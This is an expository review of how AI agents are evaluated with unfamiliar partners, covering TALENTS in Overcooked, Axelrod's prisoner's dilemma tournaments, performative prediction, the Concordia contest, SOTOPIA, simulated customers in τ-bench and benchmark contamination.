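A person may change strategy several times while working with an agent. Li, Shi and colleagues developed a method called TALENTS to follow such changes and tested it in a version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes the work, and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives more detail.

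The researchers recorded games between trained agents and used them to train a network that summarises a stretch of play and predicts the player's next actions. They grouped the summaries into types of partner, with 11 types in one kitchen. They then trained one agent with simulated partners of all types and gave it the partner's type as an input.

In the test, the agent has to infer the type. Each type c has a weight w_c, which changes after every step:

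- w̃_c = w_c · exp(−η · loss_c), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1
- new w_c = (1 − α) · w̃_c + α/K

The loss is small if type c gave a high probability to the action that the partner took. K is the number of types, η sets how fast the weights change, and α is the share of the total weight that the method spreads evenly over all types. The agent plays as if its partner belonged to the type with the highest weight.

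The even spread lets the agent abandon an outdated estimate. Suppose there are two types, and each of the partner's actions has a probability of 0.8 under type A and 0.4 under type B. After 1,200 steps, the partner changes and the two probabilities swap. If α is 0, it takes another 1,200 steps before the agent considers the two types equally likely. With the researchers' settings, η = 0.2 and α = 0.4, the agent considers type B more likely after two steps. But two untypical actions in a row could also mislead the agent.

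The researchers replaced the partner halfway through a 2,400-step episode with another held-out partner that had different preferences. A version of TALENTS with α = 0 did not update its estimate, and its reward dropped in the second half. In the full version, the leading type changed after the swap. However, both partners followed fixed policies, and the swap came at a set time whatever the agent did. The experiment therefore shows that TALENTS can follow a change of partner, but it does not test TALENTS with a partner who is learning from it.

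When partners were not swapped, TALENTS averaged 431 points with 12 held-out partners across four kitchens. GAMMA, which also trains with simulated partners but does not sort them into types, averaged 323, and an agent trained directly with a population of partners averaged 195. But TALENTS came last in Forced Coordination, the kitchen with the strictest division of labour. The researchers made the test partners by rewarding events in the game, the same kind of procedure that produced one of the three training populations.

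Li and colleagues then recruited 119 people online. Each person played in one of three kitchens, completing a four-minute round with each of the three agents in random order, and rated every agent afterwards. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either other agent. Participants also rated TALENTS higher than the population-trained agent for fluency and trust.

The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed the survey's attention checks. Judging from the published statistics, about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings. The study did not include the version with α = 0, so it cannot show whether tracking changes in strategy or some other part of the method helped people score more. The researchers also slowed all the agents to a human pace, which may have made it harder for them to plan ahead. *Adaptively Coordinating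 with Novel Partners* acknowledges that TALENTS can only generalise to partners who behave similarly to those in its training data.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to write programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 3 points each per round and two defectors earned 1 each, as in the earlier example, but a lone defector earned 5 instead of 4. The entrants finished their programs without seeing one another's, so the tournament was an early test with unfamiliar partners. Every program was both a competitor and a test item for the rest, unlike in a held-out benchmark.

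*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed the first tournament. Each of its 14 programs, plus one that chose at random, played 200 rounds with every program, including a copy of itself. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. It averaged 504 points per game, compared with the 600 that two players each earn if they always cooperate.

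The eight best programs never defected first. They earned about 600 points with one another, so their ranking depended on how they scored against the other seven. Against a program called Downing, for example, tit for tat earned 597 points, but the third-placed program, Nydegger, earned 158. Without the games against Downing, Nydegger would have won with an average of 509 points, ahead of tit for tat with 498.

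The tournament format also affected which program won. Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and had the group winners play a final. Tit for tat won only 11% of these tournaments, while the program that had originally come second won 30%. Tit for tat would have come last if the organisers had counted matches won, because a program that copies its partner can never outscore that partner.

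Axelrod published the results of his first tournament and organised a second with 63 programs, which tit for tat also won. The new entrants knew the first result, so the second tournament was not equivalent to a new test set. According to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), many of them designed programs that resembled tit for tat or cooperated well with programs like it. Tit for tat's first win therefore helped create a population that suited it.

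Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament 25,000 times with the surviving code. Tit for tat won 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. A program called Champion, which came second in the original tournament, came twelfth. Its code did not reset a count of its opponent's cooperative moves, so the count could carry over from one match to the next. The researchers corrected this error, but it is unclear whether the error had affected the original result.

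They then added programs from a library of 209 later strategies. With one to four additions, tit for tat still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments. With all 209 added, Borufsen's program ranked highest of the originals, in 16th place. Random errors also changed the order. When each move in the original tournament had a 1% chance of being flipped, Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit for tat.

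Eleven of the top 16 programs in the large tournament had learned their strategies by automated training. Glynatsi and Knight (2020) point out in *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* that developers had trained these programs to do well against the library's strategies, so many of their opponents were familiar. Their success is therefore weak evidence that they would do well with new opponents.

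Glynatsi and Knight ran 45,686 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies. Tit for tat had its best results in standard tournaments, where its median position was about a third of the way down the ranking. Trained programs led these tournaments, but programs that mostly defected did best when matches could end after any round, especially when matches were likely to be short. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tit for tat won none of 50,000 repetitions of a tournament with 176 strategies.

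Entrants can also change the population by submitting many programs. In a 2004 anniversary tournament, a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognise one another and sacrifice points to help one of the group, and three of them took the top places. Together, the tournaments support tit for tat as a good strategy among programs that mostly cooperate and retaliate, but not as the best for every population.

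### Performative prediction

In supervised learning, too, a model can change the data later used to evaluate it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it predicts that the borrower may default. The higher rate makes default more likely.

The researchers write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using model θ. They call a model θ* *performatively stable* if

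θ* = argmin over θ of E[loss(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ*)

No other model has a lower expected loss than θ* on the data that using θ* produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. A *performatively optimal* model, which can differ from θ*, has the lowest expected loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own use produces.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In a version of their example, the probability of heads is 0.70 without a prediction. When a model predicts a probability above 0.50, the true probability rises by a fifth of the amount above 0.50. A prediction of 0.70 raises it to 0.74, and retraining on the new data gives a prediction of 0.74, which raises it to 0.748. Repeated retraining leads to a stable prediction of 0.75, which matches the true probability and has an expected squared error of 0.1875. A prediction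 of about 0.83 is less accurate, since the true probability is then only 0.77, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because it makes the coin more predictable.

For agents, D would describe the partners that exist after people start using a policy. A policy would be stable if no other policy earned more with those partners. In a long prisoner's dilemma, suppose that partners learn to defect with an agent that always defects and to play tit for tat with an agent that plays tit for tat. Both policies would then be stable, but the first would earn 1 point per round and the second 3, so stability alone is not a sufficient goal for a developer.

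Performative prediction covers some strategic behaviour. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. But *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that it relies on assumptions about how smoothly the data respond to changes in the model, instead of modelling people's goals. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss has a suitable shape and small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data.

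Strategic partners may not respond so smoothly. If opponents learn to play paper against an agent that plays rock, the retrained agent plays scissors. The opponents then switch to rock, the agent to paper, and so on without end. The framework can describe this cycle, but its convergence result does not apply.

The original framework also assumes that using the same model always produces the same data, whatever people experienced earlier. Partners with long memories violate this assumption. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) relaxes it by letting the next population depend on both the model and the current population. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) also relaxes it, and gives the example of a loan applicant who needs months to build a credit history after a bank changes its criteria.

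The mix of people can also change even if no individual does. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), each group's share of the population depends on how accurate the model is for that group. Similarly, if people who work badly with an agent stopped using it, its average score would rise even though it had not improved with anyone.

### Fixed and refreshed pools

Researchers can use a fixed pool of test partners to compare agents from different years under the same conditions, but the scores become less relevant if the partners that agents meet after deployment change. Updating the pool keeps the test current, but a higher score may then reflect easier partners rather than a better agent.

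In Axelrod's second tournament, adding four or fewer programs to the original 63 usually left the winner in place, while adding 209 completely changed the top of the ranking. Results may therefore remain somewhat comparable after a small update, though many small updates can add up to a different test.

A refreshed pool can also favour or disadvantage the agent already in use. Suppose 60% of people press red at first, and an agent that always presses red becomes so common that 95% of people come to press red. The agent's expected score in a ten-round game then rises from 6 to 9.5, while that of a rival that always presses blue falls from 4 to 0.5. In a competitive game, the effect may be the opposite, because opponents have had time to learn how to beat the established agent.

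Researchers can keep a fixed pool of partners for comparisons over time, as long as the older agents still exist, and add a separate, current pool to inform decisions about deployment. Knight and colleagues could rerun Axelrod's second tournament because its code survived, but the code for the first tournament is lost.

Neither pool shows how partners would respond to an agent that nobody has used yet. Researchers could release it to a small group and test it with those people before and after they get used to it, though a small release may not change the habits of a whole population. They could also let simulated partners train with the agent and then test it again, but the result would depend on how those partners learn. To compare two agents this way, researchers would need to start with the same partners and let them adapt to each agent separately.

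## Language-model agents, whose training data are not fully known

Researchers can call a partner held out only if they know what the agent trained on. Melting Pot's users train their own agents, so they can keep the background population out of training. This is harder with language models. Developers turn a language model into an agent by giving it instructions and letting it act, but the model has already learned to predict text from a vast collection of documents that outside researchers usually cannot inspect.

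Parts of the test may already be familiar to such an agent. Its training data probably include descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma, Axelrod's tournaments and many experiments on how people behave in such games. The data may also include the test itself, which researchers call *contamination*. The test partner may be a copy of the same model, or a different model trained on much of the same text.

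A test can still be valid if the agent's training data include descriptions of the game. People who have studied bargaining may negotiate better as a result, and developers want their agents to use such knowledge. But if an agent succeeds only because the test resembles a well-known case, its score is misleading when the situations it will face in use do not resemble that case.

### The Concordia contest

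A contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024 applied Melting Pot's method to language-model agents. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe the design and results. In Concordia, agents state in ordinary language what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. The contest had five substrates:

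- In Pub Coordination, friends who prefer different pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may close unexpectedly.
- In Haggling, merchants negotiate the price of fruit.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers choose between striking and earning their daily wage. Wages rise for everyone if enough of them strike.
- In State Formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers' support.
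- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or the stag hunt.

The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a fairly small model with 9 billion parameters, so that teams with more money could not gain an advantage by using a stronger model. The teams wrote only the program around the model, which determines, for example, what information the agent stores and which prompts it sends to the model before it acts.

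For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day and receive its score on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final entries on 14 held-out scenarios. These used the same five substrates but had a different time and place, a different number of players and new background characters. The new characters followed patterns such as naive altruism or conditional cooperation. As in Melting Pot, the agents under test were sometimes the majority and sometimes the minority.

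The held-out scenarios were new to the teams. They were probably also absent from the training data of Gemma 2, which came out before the final, but that data almost certainly included text about the prisoner's dilemma. The organisers have since made the scenarios public, so later models may have been trained on them.

A language model assigned the points in each scenario, and Smith and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0, the lowest possible score, to 1, the highest. They designed most scenarios so that an agent could score well only by finding gains for everyone, which makes its score a measure of cooperation. Some held-out scenarios included uncooperative background characters to test whether agents could cope with them.

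The average score was 0.43. Only five entries scored significantly higher than the organisers' baseline, called the rational agent, and most scored about the same or significantly lower. Agents had particular trouble in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

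The rational agent and the five entries with the highest Elo ratings then played one another. Ratings from the two stages are on different scales, but readers can compare the order within each column.

| Agent | Elo, held-out scenarios | Elo, games among finalists |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 |
| Fluffy Agent | 1577 | 1538 |
| Super Agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| CGCal | 1564 | 1561 |
| Loss Aversion Agent | 1562 | 1533 |
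| Rational agent | 1477 | 1459 |

MegaMind led with the organisers' background characters but came last among the finalists, behind the baseline. It came fourth under three voting rules. MegaMind picks one of several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, while CGCal, the winner, looks for common ground with the other players and takes its own expected profit into account. It is unclear whether these designs explain the reversal. The five entries had been within 26 Elo points of one another, and a 26-point lead corresponds to a 54% chance of winning. Even on the same held-out scenarios, CGCal ranked anywhere from 2nd to 13th, depending on which of five ranking methods Smith and colleagues used.

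Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher in development than in the final. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios. But participants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest, which could have contributed to the drop. The published results cover only Gemma 2 and do not show how much better current models would do.

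### SOTOPIA and its successors

SOTOPIA (2023) is an earlier test of social skills in which two language models play characters with private goals. According to *SOTOPIA-Ω* (2025), which builds on it, SOTOPIA combines 90 scenarios and 40 characters into 450 tasks, and later studies limit each conversation to 20 turns. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) explains that a conversation receives seven ratings, such as 0 to 10 for achieving the character's goal and −10 to 0 for following social rules, and that the overall score is their average.

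Researchers often hold out the scenarios but not the partner. *SDPO* (2025) uses training scenarios written by GPT-4 that do not overlap with SOTOPIA's. In its tests, *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) paired each model with a copy of itself for 450 conversations and with GPT-4o for another 900. GPT-4o plays many characters in those 900 conversations, but giving the same model a new role does not make it a new partner. The study also tried other pairings of models in 100 scenarios.

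Researchers have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training scenarios, act as partners and judge conversations, though not necessarily all in one study. A model tuned on such material could become good at the kind of conversation that these models produce and rate highly. *SDPO* found that GPT-4o's ratings of goals and relationships closely matched those of people, which supports using it as a judge but provides little evidence about whether it behaves like a human partner.

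SOTOPIA also has a hard set, the 70 tasks on which GPT-4 did worst. Some of those low scores were probably bad luck, so comparing other models with GPT-4's original results on these tasks would be slightly unfair to GPT-4.

Later versions change the interaction. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) tests agents over a long series of conversations. Models with a simple memory got worse at achieving their goals as the series went on, while people did consistently well. *SocialVeil* (2026) adds barriers to communication.

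### Playing with a copy

A model paired with a copy of itself is in self-play, even though nobody trained the pair together. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested such pairs in games with a single move and no communication, in which each copy was told that its partner was the same model. In most kinds of two-player game, several models scored above the level expected in a Nash equilibrium. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, scored below that level in games where the players had to choose different actions. A likely reason is that two copies with the same instructions tend to choose the same action, which helps when the players' actions have to match but hurts when they have to differ. In team games with three actions, most models scored below the equilibrium level.

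An agent's behavior can also depend on what it is told about its partner. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four models play a game in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Telling a model that it was playing against itself, rather than against "another AI agent", significantly changed how much it cooperated.

Mixing models makes coordination harder. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) formed six mixed teams of three and compared each with the average for the same models in single-model teams. All six scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Most scored higher on tasks that did not require coordination, so five of the six had nearly the same total score as the single-model average. The size of the coordination loss is uncertain because most teams had only ten runs, and it varied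 with which model had which role.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that agents based on leading models struggled to coordinate even in very simple games. The researchers mainly attribute this to the agents' limited understanding of the problem and weak reasoning about what their partner believes. Options described in words have meanings that could make one stand out, unlike the identical levers in Other-Play's example, but the agents made poor use of this information.

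### Simulated customers and real people

Developers often test service agents with a language model playing the customer. In τ-bench, a widely used test of this kind, the agent works for an airline or a shop and handles requests such as changing a booking or returning an order. A conversation passes if the agent leaves the company's database in exactly the right state and, where the task requires it, gives the customer the right information.

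Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the customer's role in all 165 tasks to 451 people and to 31 models. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in 77.8% of those with the most favourable model. The typical difference was smaller, but the agent still succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people.

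The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. They tended to supply all the details at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. The table compares human customers with customers simulated by GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

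Four models that developers had tuned to imitate users or behave like humans gave lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models had trouble following the instructions for their role, not because they were more realistic.

The study also raises doubts about how τ-bench defines success. People judged 70.6% of the conversations it scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it scored as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Replacing the simulated customer with a person would therefore fix only some of the test's problems.

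In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 shop tasks, three for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, in five runs with a simulated customer, so the simulated success rate averaged 50%. With US participants, the average was 45.2%. The overall difference was small because people did better than the simulation predicted on some tasks and worse on others. Across the levels of difficulty, the two rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points.

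The largest differences were on tasks with simulated success rates of 0% and 60%, where the agent succeeded with people 30.8% and 39.0% of the time, respectively. Chance may explain part of the first difference, because an agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task would still fail all five runs 17% of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the second, though each level had only three tasks.

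The simulated customers also represented some groups better than others. The simulation was off by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for the first group and 39.4% for the second.

A high score with simulated partners therefore shows only that an agent can deal with those simulators. Averaging over thousands of simulated conversations would not remove an error that they all share. The scores might still rank agents correctly if every agent benefits equally from easy customers. Neither study can show whether they do, because each tested only one agent with people. In Wang and colleagues' Overcooked comparison, one method ranked far too high when tested with self-play partners, which is a reason not to assume that simulated partners give the right ranking.

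### Contamination and the vanishing gap

Contamination is easiest to rule out when the test is newer than the model. Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because it came out in May 2024, a month before τ-bench, and they regard contamination as a problem for newer models. They also tried several models as the customer in all 115 shop tasks. When they replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 in that role, the agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%, but they could not tell whether the newer model was more capable or had seen the benchmark. A customer model that had seen the benchmark could inflate the agent's score by asking for exactly what the test expects.

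How much contamination raises a score also depends on the training method. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, deliberately trained models on the test questions of four reasoning benchmarks and compared them with models trained on the official training questions. They measured the difference as

gap = (score after training on the test − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test

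Both scores come from the test questions, so the difference between them is not the usual generalisation gap. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family. The supervised training used worked solutions to the training questions.

| Benchmark | Before tuning | Reinforcement learning, training set | Reinforcement learning, test set | Supervised, training set | Supervised, test set |
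|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 42.0 | 64.2 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 23.5 | 36.8 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 35.5 | 52.2 |

With reinforcement learning, the gap was between −0.8% and 1.1% for this model and a smaller one, compared with 4.7% to 36% with supervised training. Chen and colleagues conclude that, for models tuned by reinforcement learning, a benchmark is no longer a sufficient test of generalisation even when its test questions are kept out of training.

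A possible, less worrying explanation for the small gap is that reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers in this experiment, taught the models little about individual questions. Training on a tenth of the MATH training questions gave almost the same score as training on all of them (73.6%). If the models did not memorise the questions, their test scores were not inflated, and the benchmark still measured performance on questions of the same kind, though not on other kinds.

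The supervised results are a poor point of comparison because supervised training usually made the models worse, even when it used the test questions. It is also hard to rule out that the models had already seen those questions. Chen and colleagues argue that leaked questions do not explain the small gap, since tuning improved on the original models. But a model that had already seen the questions could improve too, and seeing them again might add little.

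In other experiments, Chen and colleagues did find weaknesses that the ordinary test had missed. After training on a narrow group of questions, the larger model gained 7.25 percentage points on the most similar new questions and lost 2.5 on the least similar. Each of these tests had only 80 questions, so the loss is about two questions. Changing the rules had a much larger effect. When problems stated an invented rule, such as adding before multiplying, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and in the examples they describe, the model used the normal rule instead. They did not report how the untuned model did on these problems, so the failure may not come from reinforcement learning.

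Chen and colleagues tested only small models, mainly on mathematics, and none of the tasks involved a partner. A similar comparison with partners would train one agent with the test partners, as Melting Pot did with its exploiters, and a second agent with different partners. If the first agent is a good estimate of the best response, the gap between their normalised scores is 1 minus the second agent's score. A gap near zero could mean that the second agent adapts well, or that the two groups of partners need similar help.

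### Making tests less familiar

Newly written scenarios prevent an agent from remembering the exact test, and language models can produce them with little effort. But a scenario is new only to models trained before it was published, and its story can be new while the underlying game is familiar. The strike in Labor Collective Action, for example, resembles many textbook problems about contributing to a common good.

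Researchers can change the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) does this with several classic experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Normally, both get nothing after a rejection, but in the altered version the responder gets 40 points. An agent that follows the new payoffs should reject an offer of 30, while an agent that relies on the usual rules might accept it. An offer of 50 cannot distinguish the two agents, because accepting is right under both versions. The study classifies a model by the share of its decisions that fit the altered payoffs. It also includes a version with a new story and the old payoffs, to separate the effects of wording and incentives.

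Such changes could help settle a dispute about tournaments. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models could not have relied on memorisation to succeed against new opponents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This is a good argument against remembered sequences of moves, but a model could still remember tit for tat, which does well against many opponents. If the payoffs are changed so that cooperation is the better choice whatever the opponent does, an agent that still retaliates is probably following the remembered strategy.

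Small details of a test can also create agreement between partners. In the naming game from *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, agents choose from ten names and normally earn points by matching. If all agents see the names in the same order, they can match by picking the first one. An additional version of the game therefore shuffles the list separately for each agent, much as Other-Play renames the options.

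Altered games test whether an agent pays attention to the rules, but not whether it can work with people. To test that, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then testing the agents with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. They also recommend reporting whether the agents rank the same in both tests. Researchers who use recorded conversations to improve a simulator should evaluate it on conversations with different people. Simply telling a simulator to act more like a person may not work. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

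Models from other developers are cheaper partners than people, and testing with them avoids the advantage that copies of the same model may have when they work together. But dividing partners by company is less reliable than dividing tissue images by hospital, because models from two companies may have learned from many of the same documents, and one may even have trained on text that the other generated. Researchers can check how much this overlap matters by testing each agent on the same tasks with a copy of itself, with other models and with people.
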